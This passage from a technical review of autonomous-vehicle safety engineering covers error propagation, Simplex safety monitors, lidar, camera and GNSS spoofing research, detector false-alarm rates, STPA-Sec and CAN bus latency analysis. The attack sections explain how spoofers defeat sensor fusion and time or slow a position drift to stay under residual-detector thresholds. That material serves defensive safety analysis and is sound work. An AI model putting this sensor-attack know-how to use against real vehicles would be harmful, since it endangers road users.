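The constant λₘ⁰ is the rate at which m produces errors by itself. The sums run over every module u in the stage just before m and over the times tⱼ of u's past errors. Each of those errors raises m's error rate by α, and the increase then fades at a rate set by β. On average, one upstream error causes α/β further errors. If α were 0.6 per second and β were 3 per second, five detector errors would cause one more error downstream on average, and each increase in the error rate would halve in 0.23 seconds.

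The data don't label which downstream errors came from upstream, so the fitting procedure alternates between estimating the probability that each error has a given upstream cause and updating α, β and λ⁰ to match. To save computing time, Pan and colleagues cut the recording into short windows and look for causes only within the same window as the error. On artificial data with a true propagation strength of 0.3, the estimates averaged about 0.28 with 100 windows and 0.25 with 500, because shorter windows cut off more causes.

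Pan and colleagues took their driving data from a simulated car in which a camera detector and a lidar detector feed a module that locates objects. They made the detectors miss objects with probabilities based on published tests in bad weather, from 25% for lidar in snow to 60% for both sensors in fog. They ran each of seven scenarios 30 times, for 200 seconds per run. They fitted the model to the first 180 seconds and predicted the number of errors in the last 20.

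The model's predictions had the smallest average error in all seven scenarios, but three older reliability models without propagation did about as well when the bad weather was constant. The new model was clearly better only when the bad weather was intermittent. Pan and colleagues plot these results without listing the values, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

The comparison also used a weak baseline. In the intermittent scenarios, the misses occurred between 50 and 100 seconds and from 150 seconds to the end. A model with a constant error rate averages over the quiet periods, but it was used to predict a stretch in which the weather was bad throughout. A baseline that used the error rate of the last few seconds would have been fairer.

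In a fault tree, the ratio α/β could help estimate how often a detector error reaches the next module. But the equation leaves out a module's own past errors, so the model cannot represent a detector whose first miss makes a second more likely. A shared cause can also be mistaken for propagation. If fog disturbs two modules directly and one reacts a moment later, the data will look as though the module that reacted first had passed its errors to the other. This was not a problem in the simulation, because the researchers introduced the upstream errors themselves.

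### A monitor and a fallback

Both the budget and the pattern limits require someone to measure a network's failure rate. The Simplex architecture is meant to keep the system safe whatever that rate is. Lui Sha and others developed it so that engineers could test new controllers on running equipment without endangering it, and researchers now use it to contain neural networks.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes the architecture's three parts. A high-performance controller, here the neural network, normally runs the system. A simple safe controller can do little more than stop or stabilise the system, but engineers can verify this controller with conventional methods. A safety monitor watches the system's state and switches to the safe controller when the state becomes dangerous.

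The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still succeed. For simple systems, engineers can calculate the set of states from which the safe controller is certain to recover, and the monitor must act before the system leaves that set. For more complicated systems, they set limits on speed and on distance to obstacles. In the running example, the safe controller brakes fully, which stops the car from 20 m/s in 25 m. If measuring the distance and switching over take 150 ms, the car travels another 3 m, so the monitor must act by the time the van is 28 m away, regardless of how many frames the network missed it in.

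In the fault tree, the hazard is now the output of an AND gate. The car hits the van only if the network misses it and the backup, made up of the monitor and the safe controller, also fails. If the network fails in 8% of approaches and the backup fails independently in 1 of 10,000, the probability of a collision is 8 in a million per approach. Most of the proof of safety now concerns the backup, which is easier to verify than the network.

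The two controllers can share a computer if they are isolated from each other. Nesti and colleagues run the network under Linux and the safety functions under a real-time operating system on the same chip, and isolate the two with a software layer called a hypervisor. The monitor can then also respond when the network delivers its output too late. They demonstrated the design on an inverted pendulum and a small rover. They warn that switching back and forth between controllers can make a system unstable, so the rule for returning control to the network needs as much care as the rule for taking it away.

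### When the safety layer may use learned outputs

A simple monitor uses little information about the scene and tends to intervene too often. Perception Simplex, a version of Simplex for obstacle detection, uses a conventional algorithm that groups lidar measurements into objects. Its developers proved that the algorithm detects any obstacle whose height is at least kx + b, where x is the distance to the obstacle and k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If k were 0.01 and b were 0.1 m, an obstacle 60 m away would have to be at least 0.7 m tall. However, the algorithm has no information about where the lanes are, so the car may stop for a vehicle parked beside its path.

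A neural network could tell the safety layer where the lanes are, but safety standards normally keep unverified outputs out of that layer. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) works out when an exception is harmless. It represents the software as a graph whose arrows show which functions depend on which, and examines whether the safety layer still protects the car when the learned obstacle detector fails.

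Whether the safety layer can use another function's output depends on how that function is connected to the obstacle detector. If the detector depends on the function, the safety layer must not use it, because a fault in it could disable both the detector and its backup. The safety layer also may not use functions that depend on the detector, since this would create a loop that the proof does not cover. It may use a function with no path to or from the detector, such as lane detection in their design.

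The proof guarantees safety only if the lane detection is correct. Bansal and colleagues defend this by comparing it with the brakes, which every such design assumes will work, and by pointing out that a car with wrong lane information is in danger anyway. They add that the exception introduces no new failure modes, but their own formulas suggest otherwise. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault leads to an unsafe action, f₂ the same for an obstacle fault, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault misleads the safety layer. When both learned functions are wrong, the probability of an unsafe action is:

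| Design | Formula | With f₁ = 0.5, f₂ = 0.8, f₃ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 0.9 |
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 0.5 |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 0.7 |

The extra risk comes from cases where the network misses the stalled van and also misplaces the lane boundary. The safety layer then locates the van in the next lane and only eases off the accelerator, whereas Perception Simplex would have braked.

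How often this happens depends on whether the two faults tend to occur together. The proof calls the two functions "independent", but this means only that neither uses the other's output. In the experiments, the same driving network produces both outputs from the same camera and lidar, so fog or a low sun could spoil both at once. Faults in the two functions therefore can't be assumed to be statistically independent, just as faults in two frames can't.

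Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of the exception by simulating a missed obstacle. They replayed driving commands recorded on an empty road, with ten runs for each design. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the network alone crashed every time and both Simplex designs always stopped. When it was in the neighbouring lane, Perception Simplex completed the route in one run out of ten and Synergistic Simplex in seven, a large difference even for so few runs. All the obstacles were stationary, the weather was clear and lane detection was assumed to be correct, so the runs did not test the case in which the new design is weaker.

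Information can also flow from the safety layer to the planner. In a separate simulation, the safety layer sent the planner the location of the missed obstacle so that it could try to find another route before the brakes came on. The car completed 29 of 39 runs. This link is easier to accept because the safety layer checks the new plan before the car follows it and brakes if the plan is unsafe.

### One sensor for both layers

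A verified algorithm still depends on correct measurements. Bansal and colleagues use lidar for both the network and the safety layer in their system. They explicitly assume that no sensor fails or delivers late or corrupted data, and they leave sensor failure to other methods. That is a reasonable way to limit a proof, but a fault tree that uses the result has to include sensor failure.

In the earlier calculation, the network and its backup failed together in 8 of a million approaches. If a fault blinds the shared lidar in one approach in 1,000, both fail at once, and the total rises to about 1,008 in a million. Better verification of the monitor would barely reduce that total. The lidar fault belongs in the tree as a separate event above the AND gate.

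One remedy is to give the monitor its own sensor of a different type, but conditions such as heavy snow could still blind both sensors. Engineers would therefore need to measure how often both miss the same object and enter that figure in the fault tree, instead of multiplying two separate miss rates.

A system with a monitor still needs an error budget. The car still relies on the network to detect obstacles too low for the monitor's guarantee, and moving obstacles unless they are moving away from the car. Unnecessary braking also needs a limit, because a car that stops without reason may be hit from behind. But for large stationary obstacles, a verified monitor with its own sensor is a better basis for a safety claim than a miss rate measured on single images.

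## Experiments on sensor tampering

A safety monitor with its own sensor protects a car only while that sensor measures correctly. Mud and snow can spoil a measurement. An attacker can also spoil it, without touching the car or its software, by interfering with the light, radio waves or sound that reach the car's sensors.

### How interference becomes an error

*Towards Intelligent Security for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Zhai, Kanellopoulos and colleagues, 2022) lists attacks and faults that can affect a drone and classifies them with the Error Library's types. Jamming drowns out the signal a sensor depends on, and the missing readings are an omission. Spoofing feeds the sensor a counterfeit signal, which results in a commission if the sensor reports an object that isn't there, or a value error if it reports a plausible but wrong position.

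In a replay attack, an attacker records sensor data during normal operation and later substitutes it for the current data. If the attacker replaces the car's current frames with frames from a minute ago, when the road was empty, the detector correctly reports that the frames show an empty road, and the car drives into the van. Replayed readings are hard to distinguish from genuine ones because they have the same statistical distribution.

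The table shows the main effects on each type of sensor. Most of it comes from *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a review of 121 papers on attacks against cars, ground robots and drones.

| Sensor | Interference | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Printed patterns, projected images or strong light | Missed object (omission), false object (commission), wrong label or position (value) |
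| Camera | Sound that disturbs the image stabiliser | Blurred image (value), which can hide objects or create false ones |
| Lidar | False laser returns | Ghost object (commission), hidden object (omission), wrong position of the car itself (value) |
| Radar | Jamming or false echoes | Hidden object (omission), ghost object (commission), wrong distance or angle (value) |
| Satellite positioning | Jamming or counterfeit signals | No position (omission), or a plausible wrong position or time (value) |
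| Inertial sensors | Sound or electromagnetic interference | False acceleration or rotation (value) |

A hidden pedestrian is an omission only if each object counts as an item, as with the detector's own mistakes. Some attacks also cause timing errors by making images or lidar data slow to process.

An attacker can deceive lidar with something as simple as a flat mirror. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) found, in physical experiments and in simulation, that a mirror can make objects appear or vanish in the lidar data. The false data led Autoware, an open-source driving system, into hazardous manoeuvres. A polished tanker lorry could presumably cause similar errors by accident.

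### From a laser to a braking car

Zhang, Luo and colleagues point out that fooling one component does not necessarily endanger the vehicle. To trace how an attack could lead to physical harm, they draw a System Error Propagation Graph for each attack. The nodes represent the physical attack, errors in the system's components, and physical consequences such as a collision. Each arrow between nodes carries a condition that must hold for the error to spread. An arrow can start from several nodes, so the graph can represent sensor fusion, where a camera error and a lidar error combine into one.

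Each node also has attributes that describe how exactly the attacker controls the error (precision), whether the error lasts for one frame or many (continuity), how intense it is, how far it is from the vehicle, and whether the target is moving. Rules govern how these attributes change along a path. For example, an attack that succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames can have at most medium continuity, but a tracker can raise this to high by filling in the gaps.

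The paper's worked example is an attack in which false laser returns create a ghost vehicle. In the simplest attack path, the lidar detector reports the ghost just ahead of the car, and the planner brakes hard. This requires a ghost at very close range, but nearby objects produce dense lidar measurements that are difficult to imitate. Zhang, Luo and colleagues consider ghosts within 5 m still difficult to create against modern lidars and robust detectors.

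A longer path, through the tracker and the prediction module, is more practical. The ghost appears farther away and moves from frame to frame. The tracker combines the detections into one object and estimates its speed, and the prediction module calculates where it will go. If a ghost in the next lane seems to drift sideways at 1.5 m/s, the module predicts that it will reach the middle of the car's lane, 3.5 m away, in a little over two seconds. The planner then brakes for the ghost. This works only if the ghost lasts for many frames and the car gives lidar data more weight than camera data when combining them.

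In the Error Library's terms, a commission error at the detector leads to a commission error at the tracker, then to a false prediction and an unneeded brake command. An EMV2 model could record all of these steps, but it would not ordinarily record the conditions on distance and continuity that determine whether the attack works.

The graphs are qualitative. Two specialists independently drew each one by hand and then settled their differences. Fifteen researchers in vehicle security each checked a graph of a paper they had written or knew well. On each of six aspects of correctness, at least 90% called the graph correct or largely correct, but only 53% approved of how it represented uncertainty. These ratings are good evidence that the graphs describe the papers faithfully, but they don't establish that the attacks would work on the road.

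### What fusion, tracking and planning stop

Fusion is the main obstacle to attacks on a single sensor. If an attacker removes a pedestrian from the lidar data, the camera may still detect the pedestrian. The review lists 59 attacks on object detection or localization, of which researchers had evaluated only 4 with fusion in place. For the other 55, success against one sensor is weak evidence of danger to a car with several.

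Some attacks succeed despite sensor fusion. Researchers have built objects whose shapes hide them from both camera and lidar, and have placed false lidar points where the lidar dominates the combined result. Fusion can also fail when satellite positioning briefly outweighs the other sensors.

Tracking stops many short attacks, because the tracker bridges brief gaps in detection and a ghost object in one frame is unlikely to cause braking. One team found it much harder to sustain a false prediction over six frames than to produce it in one. A tracker can also make an attack worse, because once it starts tracking a ghost, it keeps reporting it between detections.

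Ordinary design choices in prediction and planning stop other attacks. Researchers have attacked a neural predictor in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, but Apollo uses it only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Another attack makes a parked car seem about to move, but Apollo does not predict motion for stationary objects, so the attack should fail there. Hiding a stop sign from the camera matters only if the car has no map that shows the sign. These judgements come mainly from analysing software and published papers, without repeating each attack on a complete vehicle.

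The review also proposes 12 attacks that it describes as neglected. Several interfere with two sensors together, such as camera and lidar or satellite and inertial positioning, so that sensor fusion no longer helps. These seem the most serious because they remove the defence that blocks most of the others.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues tried three of the 12 on recorded drives from nuScenes. In one, they changed a car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker discarded the car's track and started a new one, which left the prediction module with too little history to predict where the car would go. In another, an error of less than a metre in the position of the car carrying the sensors shifted every object around it, and the module predicted that another vehicle would accelerate towards it. In the third, they delayed the lidar data relative to the camera data. They demonstrated each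 one once and reported no success rates.

The review does not cover networks that turn images directly into driving commands. Such a network has no separate tracker or planner where a designer could stop the error.

### Tests at driving speed

Until recently, researchers had tested lidar attacks only on stationary or very slow targets, from at most 15 m away. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) attacked a car travelling at 60 km/h, starting from 110 m away. Their equipment stood beside a straight, flat road and hid objects from the lidar with a success rate of at least 96% until the car was 20 m away, which they took as the braking distance at that speed.

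At the deceleration of 8 m/s² assumed for the running example, a car needs 17.4 m to stop from 60 km/h. If an obstacle appears 20 m ahead, the car therefore has about 0.16 seconds, or three camera frames, to detect it and apply the brakes.

Sato and colleagues also tested an attack designed for newer lidars, which check whether returning pulses are their own. It succeeded every time until the car was 40 m away.

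The test at 60 km/h measured the output of the lidar and detector. In a separate removal test, Autoware controlled the vehicle, which failed to detect an SUV-sized object and crashed into it. This test ran at 5 km/h on a private road to avoid damage. Together, the results make a high-speed crash plausible, although neither test produced one.

In *The Ghost Navigator*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) attacked satellite positioning in systems that combine it with lidar and inertial sensors. They chose moments when the vehicle was accelerating or cruising at high speed, because the false satellite position can then outweigh the lidar position. When this happens, the system's check for outliers, which is meant to remove faulty readings, discards the correct lidar position.

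The attack had an 82% success rate in pushing the vehicle off the road, compared with 59.5% for an earlier attack that was not timed to the vehicle's motion. The success rate for pushing the vehicle into oncoming traffic rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, and the average time to drive it off the road fell from 20.2 to 16.6 seconds. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues evaluated the attack using driving data and two real fusion systems, and report that they also validated it on actual autonomous vehicles.

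Attackers can also corrupt a car's estimate of its position through its lidar. In tests on ground vehicles, *SLAMSpoof* (2025) caused position errors of more than 4.2 m, which exceeds the width of a typical lane, in all three localization algorithms tested. A follow-up, *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), succeeded nearly 100% of the time against three algorithms. Its real-world data came from a lidar and an inertial sensor mounted like those of a small robot. The researchers recorded the data under attack and compared the paths calculated from it with undisturbed ones, so no vehicle used the false position to steer.

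### Do a fault and an attack look alike?

Hugues and Cancila state that a faulty sensor and an attacked one behave similarly from the system's point of view. They base this on the drone paper by Zhai and colleagues, which Hugues co-wrote. Zhai and colleagues argue from how errors are classified. For instance, they treat lost data packets as the same type of error whether weak reception or an attacker caused them. They do not compare measurements from broken and attacked sensors. Their main example is a simulation in which sound makes a drone's sensor report the wrong roll angle. Vibration from a loose mounting might well produce a similar reading.

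The SEI (2024), introducing a podcast with Hugues, also notes that cyber-physical systems often cannot distinguish faults from attacks. Bulusu observes that precise, intermittent attacks are hard to tell from natural disturbances by statistics alone, and classifies a disturbance's origin separately from its effect. These observations support Procter and Feiler's view that safety and security analysts can sometimes share one error model.

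The probability that tampering will defeat two sensors at once is hard to estimate. Heavy snow can also blind both sensors, but engineers can measure how often that happens. Someone could leave an object in the road that both sensors miss on nearly every approach. The risk then depends on how often people do this, which engineers can't determine from test images.

Redundancy has the same weakness. Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint*, explain that an intelligent attacker can exploit a vulnerability that all the redundant copies share. The attacker also chooses when to act, as the satellite experiments show, whereas a random fault is not timed to coincide with, for example, a car accelerating.

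Even the classification by Zhai and colleagues needs information about the attacker, because it gives the same label, "value error", to attacks that one of their detectors can catch and attacks that it can't. The detector adds a small random signal to the control commands, which shows up in genuine sensor readings but not in replayed ones. It works against an attacker who only records and replays data, but Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that it fails against one who has worked out how the system responds to commands.

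Hugues and Cancila's claim therefore holds for an individual reading but not for how often errors occur or in what combinations. Engineers can use the same error types and paths for faults and attacks. In the fault tree, it is safer to assume that the attack on a given sensor succeeds and check whether the car still avoids the hazard. They should not give an attack a random failure rate.

### A drift below the threshold

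An attacker can also choose the size of the error. Suppose the car is 1.8 m wide and drives in the middle of a 3.5 m lane, with 0.85 m to spare on each side. It steers by satellite positions that arrive once a second. A detector compares the sideways movement between two successive positions with the sideways movement measured by the wheel and inertial sensors. The difference is called the residual.

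In normal driving, the residual varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. The detector raises an alarm when the residual exceeds 0.4 m in either direction. If the noise follows a normal distribution, a false alarm occurs about once every 4.4 hours.

A receiver fault that suddenly shifts the reported position by 3.5 m triggers the alarm at once. If an attacker instead shifts the reported position to the right by 0.1 m each second, the car steers left to compensate and crosses the lane line after 9 seconds. The average residual is still 0.1 m, so the chance of an alarm by then is about 1 in 80. After 35 seconds the car is a full lane off course, and the chance of an alarm has risen only to about 1 in 20.

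The detector could instead add up the residuals. Let rₖ be the latest residual and Sₖ the running total:

Sₖ = max(0, Sₖ₋₁ + rₖ − 0.05)

The detector subtracts 0.05 m each time so that ordinary noise does not accumulate, and raises an alarm when the total passes 0.8 m. A second total covers drift in the other direction. Together they give a false alarm roughly every two to three hours.

| Change in satellite position | Car reaches the lane line | Fixed threshold | Running total |
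|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps by 3.5 m | Soon, unless the car reacts | Alarm at the first false position | Alarm at the first false position |
| Drifts by 0.1 m per second | After 9 s | 1 in 80 chance of an alarm by then | Alarm after about 16 s, with the car 1.6 m off course |
| Drifts by 0.05 m per second | After 17 s | 1 in 250 chance of an alarm by then | Usually no alarm by then |

The running total works much better against the faster drift, but still detects it too late to keep the car in its lane. An attacker who knows the design can slow the drift. At 0.05 m per second, the subtraction cancels the drift and the total does not grow on average.

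Natural faults can drift too. Bulusu notes that a sensor's bias can build up slowly and go unnoticed until the controller becomes unstable. But an attacker can choose a drift rate to suit the detector's settings, whereas a worn sensor drifts at a rate unrelated to them.

The same problem affects vehicle platoons, in which vehicles follow one another under automatic control. *Resource-Aware Stealthy Attacks in Vehicle Platoons* (2025), a theoretical study, shows that some attacks do not affect the residual once the platoon is driving steadily. The study suggests varying how the detector calculates the residual so that an attacker cannot plan around it. It adds that a detector must distinguish attacks from normal changes of speed to avoid false alarms.

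### Detectors, recovery and false alarms

Newer detectors look at how the evidence develops over time. Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026), in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving*, train a neural network to recognise gradual attacks from a residual like the one above. They compared it with other models on three subsets of real driving data, using the F1-score, which combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct. It had the best score on two subsets, at 0.95 and 0.98. On one subset it also recognised the start of an attack within four samples, but there were only two such starts.

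An F1-score from a test set can overstate how well an attack detector will work in a car in daily use, because attacks are far rarer on the road than in the test set. Suppose half the test samples are attacks, the detector finds 95% of them, and 95% of its alarms are correct. It therefore flags 5% of normal samples. At one sample a second, that is 180 false alarms per hour of normal driving. If the car is under attack for one hour in 10,000, only about one alarm in 500 is real.

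A careful spoofer may keep the false route consistent with the car's movements and the road network. According to *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026), this can evade filters that compare distances and positions. The paper proposes comparing manoeuvres instead. If the satellite positions show the car going straight while the camera shows it turning, one of them is wrong.

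The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds. If a car brakes hard, another vehicle may hit it from behind. A milder response is to replace the suspect sensor's readings with a prediction. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (2025) describes a drone that descends because of false satellite data. The system detects the conflict between the drone's commands and its satellite readings, estimates its altitude from a physical model and returns it to a safe height. It recovered faster than two earlier methods. However, recovery schemes of this kind need mission planners to choose safe destinations beforehand.

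Predictions also become less accurate with time. If a car at 20 m/s relies on a speed measurement that is 1% wrong, its estimated position drifts by 0.2 m per second. A false alarm that makes the car ignore satellite positioning for 10 seconds could therefore add 2 m of error, which might be acceptable on a straight motorway but dangerous near a junction.

*Chameleon* (2026) uses a similar replacement for a different problem, attacks that corrupt a program's memory. When its detector raises an alarm, a learned substitute replaces the affected part of the program. The substitute reproduces the original's behaviour closely (R² = 0.96 on average), so a false alarm reduces precision only slightly. If the detector misses an attack, the corrupted part may continue to run.

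Since most alarms may be false, it makes sense to treat each one as evidence rather than proof. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) therefore interprets alerts with Bayesian inference before starting recovery. This approach did much better than existing methods of estimating the system's state, especially when attacks were long or affected several sensors. The test was a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, so it gives little evidence of how the approach would perform in a car in traffic.

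Restarting the controller is another form of recovery. In one design that Al Maruf and colleagues analyse, the attack and the restoration together last at most four control cycles. At 50 ms per cycle, the car in the running example would travel 4 m in that time. The analysis assumes that nobody is spoofing or jamming the sensors. Restarting would not help against a spoofer, because the controller would receive the same false signal afterwards.

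*Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025) reviews methods that measure how much physical damage an attacker can do before anyone notices. For a safety analysis, this is more useful than detection and false-alarm rates, which do not measure damage. In the drift example, the fixed threshold usually lets the faster drift carry the car a full lane off course, while the running total stops it at about 1.6 m.

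### Attacks in STPA-Sec and EMV2

STPA-Sec extends the hazard analysis method STPA to security. Analysts first list the losses to prevent, then the hazards that could lead to them, and then the control actions that could cause each hazard. They then look for accidental causes, as in ordinary STPA, and also for attacks. Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026) argue in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws and differ mainly in intent, so one correction may prevent both.

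The method was tried in a wargame about drones guarding a base. The drones had a computer vision model and an AI agent, and one person supervised them. A defending team used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks, while an attacking team, which had incomplete knowledge of the system, used a modified version of it. The attackers proposed 21 attacks. The defenders had not anticipated 11 of them, and 10 of the 21 were at least partly successful.

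Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec helps defenders anticipate attacks. It may, but the defenders missed more than half of the attacks, and no comparison team used another method. At least one outcome, for patterned patches meant to hide people from the vision model, remained open because it needed a practical test.

One successful attack used ambiguous signs of activity to draw a drone away from the real intruder. The drone was supposed to investigate such signs, so the attack could work even if every sensor reading was correct. The Error Library has no obvious sensor error type for this attack. STPA-Sec can represent it easily because the analysis starts from the missing alert.

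EMV2 represents attacks by their effects. For example, it models a spoofed satellite receiver as a source of value errors, which a tool can trace to the brakes like any other value errors. *Architecture-Level Security Concerns in a Safety Critical System* (Procter, 2018) also lists tools that use AADL models to trace an attack's impact and to build attack trees, which resemble fault trees.

A shared model can also show when a security measure affects safety. In Procter's example, stronger encryption needs more processor time, which delays messages and may create a new hazard. This effect might not appear in separate safety and security models.

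The error type does not record what the attacker knows, how long the attack can last or whether it can affect two sensors at once. An engineer can add this information to the model, using the attributes in the propagation graphs as a guide. The information matters most when the engineer declares a component an error sink. A residual detector may stop a sudden jump in position but let a slow drift through, so if it is declared a sink for all value errors, the analysis will miss the drift.

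## Bus latency and late data: analysis and experiments

Late data can make a car act on a wrong position, even if nobody has tampered with its sensors and every measurement was correct when it was made. Every component between the camera and the brakes adds some delay, and the car keeps moving in the meantime.

### Where the delay comes from

Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, measured this delay on a full-size car that drove with publicly available neural networks. One of them, DriveVA, took 1.03 seconds to compute a plan from its camera images (its inference time). The median time from reading the newest image to finishing the plan was 1.50 seconds, because the software also had to prepare the images and publish the result. The car then followed each plan until the next one was ready, so the median age of the image behind the plan in use was 2.26 seconds.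 An engineer who knew only the inference time would have underestimated the age of the data by more than half.

Other delays arise between programs and between computers. A message may have to wait for a shared bus and then takes time to cross it. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes how programs on one computer exchange sensor data using ROS 2, a common software framework for robots. They convert the data to a standard message type, pack the message into bytes, queue it, and unpack it at the other end. Scheduling adds delay when another program is using the processor. Sampling adds more when a component runs at fixed intervals, because data that arrive just after one run has started must wait for the next.

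### Waiting for a priority bus

CAN (Controller Area Network) is a bus used in most cars. A message carries at most eight bytes of data, which is too few for a camera image but enough for a distance or a brake command. Each message has an identifier that also sets its priority. When several computers try to transmit at once, the message with the lowest identifier goes first, but it does not interrupt a transmission that has already started.

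Davis, Burns and colleagues (2007), in *Controller Area Network (CAN) schedulability analysis*, give the standard equations for the longest time a message can take:

R = J + w + C

w = B + Σₖ ⌈(w + Jₖ + τ) / Tₖ⌉ Cₖ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| R | Worst-case response time, from the event that triggers the message to its arrival |
| J | Longest time the sender's software takes to queue the message |
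| w | Longest wait in the queue |
| C | Longest transmission time of the message |
| B | Transmission time of the longest lower-priority message, which may have just started |
| Jₖ, Tₖ, Cₖ | For each higher-priority message k: its queuing time, the shortest interval between copies, and its transmission time |
| τ | Time to send one bit |

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ round up to a whole number, so each term counts how many copies of message k can be sent first. Because w appears on both sides, engineers start with w = B, calculate the right-hand side, use the result as the new w and repeat until w stops changing.

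A message with eight bytes of data has at most 135 bits, which take 0.27 ms to send at 500 kbit/s. Suppose the bus carries three such messages, listed from highest to lowest priority: wheel speeds every 5 ms, brake commands every 10 ms, and obstacle distances every 50 ms. The senders queue them without delay, so J is zero.

The obstacle distance has the lowest priority, so B is 0 and w starts at 0. One copy of each of the other messages can go first, which makes w 0.54 ms. Repeating the calculation with w = 0.54 ms gives the same value, so R is 0.54 + 0.27 = 0.81 ms. The brake command also takes up to 0.81 ms, since it may wait for one obstacle-distance message and one wheel-speed message. The wheel speeds take up to 0.54 ms.

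Now a fault or an attacker makes the wheel-speed sender transmit every 0.3 ms. The calculation for the obstacle distance again starts with w = 0.54 ms, but two wheel-speed messages can now go first in that time, so w rises to 0.81 ms. That leaves time for a third message, and w keeps rising in steps of 0.27 ms until it settles at 2.97 ms. R is then 3.24 ms.

| Interval between wheel-speed messages | Worst-case response time of the obstacle distance |
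|---|---|
| 5 ms | 0.81 ms |
| 0.5 ms | 1.08 ms |
| 0.3 ms | 3.24 ms |
| 0.28 ms | 8.10 ms |
| 0.27 ms | No limit: the message may never get through |

Even a delay of 8.10 ms matters little here, because the car travels only 16 cm in that time. But when wheel-speed messages are sent every 0.27 ms, they take up all the bus's capacity and neither of the other messages gets through. A rate error in one sender therefore causes the omission of every lower-priority message, including the brake command. A test that checked only moderate overload would not reveal this failure.

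Researchers published the equation for w in 1994, and car makers relied on tools built around it. Davis and colleagues showed that it can underestimate how long a message takes. In their example, three messages of 1 ms each keep a slower bus 97% busy. The equation gives 3 ms for the lowest-priority message, within its deadline of 3.25 ms. But the first copy of that message holds up more urgent ones, which then delay the second copy, so the second copy takes 3.5 ms, missing its deadline. The correction is to check every copy sent before the backlog clears. In the first four rows of the table, the backlog clears before the next obstacle distance is due, so the simple equation gives the right answer.

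A CAN bus can also turn a value error into a timing error. If electrical noise corrupts a message, the receivers normally detect this with a checksum and the sender transmits it again. Each repeat adds up to 31 bits of signalling plus the message itself, which together take about 0.33 ms at this speed.

### The age of data at the end of a chain

*Timing Analysis of Asynchronized Distributed Cause-Effect Chains* (Günzel, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defines maximum data age as the longest time from sampling a value to the last moment an actuator acts on it. The analysis allows for computers with unsynchronised clocks, which cars usually have.

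Suppose each stage runs at fixed intervals, reads the newest input available and overwrites its own previous output. An image is ready at most one response time after the camera starts taking it. It then remains the newest image until the next one replaces it, up to one period later, and the detector may read it just before that happens. The same applies to the detector's output and to every later stage. Each stage can therefore add its period T and its worst-case response time R:

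Maximum data age ≤ Σ (Tᵢ + Rᵢ)

*Bridging the Gap between ROS 2 and Classical Real-Time Scheduling* (2024) uses this bound and credits it to earlier work by Davare and colleagues. For example, a camera might have a period of 50 ms and a response time of 10 ms, a combined detector and tracker 50 ms and 40 ms, and a planner 20 ms and 5 ms. The bound is then 60 + 90 + 25 = 175 ms, and a car at 20 m/s travels 3.5 m in that time.

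The three response times total 55 ms. The other 120 ms comes from sampling, so halving the detector's response time with a faster processor would save only 20 ms. A bus counts as another stage. If a separate program put the tracker's output on the CAN bus every 50 ms by its own clock, this stage would add at most 50.81 ms, nearly all of it spent waiting for that program to run.

This bound is safe but pessimistic. Günzel and colleagues obtain lower figures by simulating the schedule on each computer, which requires knowing how all its tasks interact. Measuring a few runs can't replace this kind of analysis, because the brakes can respond later when software elsewhere runs faster. *Scheduling Cause-Effect Chains without Timing Anomalies in End-to-End Latency* (2026) gives an example in which an unrelated program finishes early and a chain's reaction time becomes longer. A task in the chain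 starts sooner than usual, just before its new input arrives, and doesn't read that input until a whole period later.

### Checking latency in an AADL model

Engineers can do this addition before anyone builds the car. In an AADL model, they define a flow from the camera through the detector and planner to the brakes, give each component an expected latency and period, and set a limit for the whole flow. A tool adds up the contributions and compares the total with the limit. If the limit were 150 ms, the full total of 175 ms would exceed it, even though the response times alone add up to only 55 ms.

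*Safety-Critical Systems & AADL* (Feiler, 2008) distinguishes latency caused by processing, sampling and physical signals. The slides also show how a hardware decision can add delay. On some shared processors, each program runs only in its own recurring time slot, called a partition. If data reach the next partition only in the following cycle, each transfer adds a full partition period. With a 50 ms period, passing data from detector to planner to brake controller adds 100 ms, however fast the programs are.

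This kind of calculation showed that the helicopter warning system missed its response time. The calculation covers only normal operation, so engineers still need a late-delivery label in the error model for abnormal conditions such as a flooded bus.

### How late data become other errors

A late position is a value error if the planner treats it as current. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network* (Weng and Yun, 2026) approximates the position error as vL and the error in direction as ωL, where v is speed, ω is the rate of turn and L is the delay. A car turning at 0.2 radians per second (about 11° per second) turns 2° in 175 ms, so an obstacle 30 m ahead appears about 1 m to one side of its true position. The delay also adds vL to the stopping distance, which rises from 25 m to 28.5 m in the running example.

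A timestamp lets the planner correct for the car's own movement since the camera took the image. This works for a stalled van but not for a pedestrian who has since changed direction. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes TILDE, a tool that tracks the freshness of each message while the system runs and detects missed deadlines.

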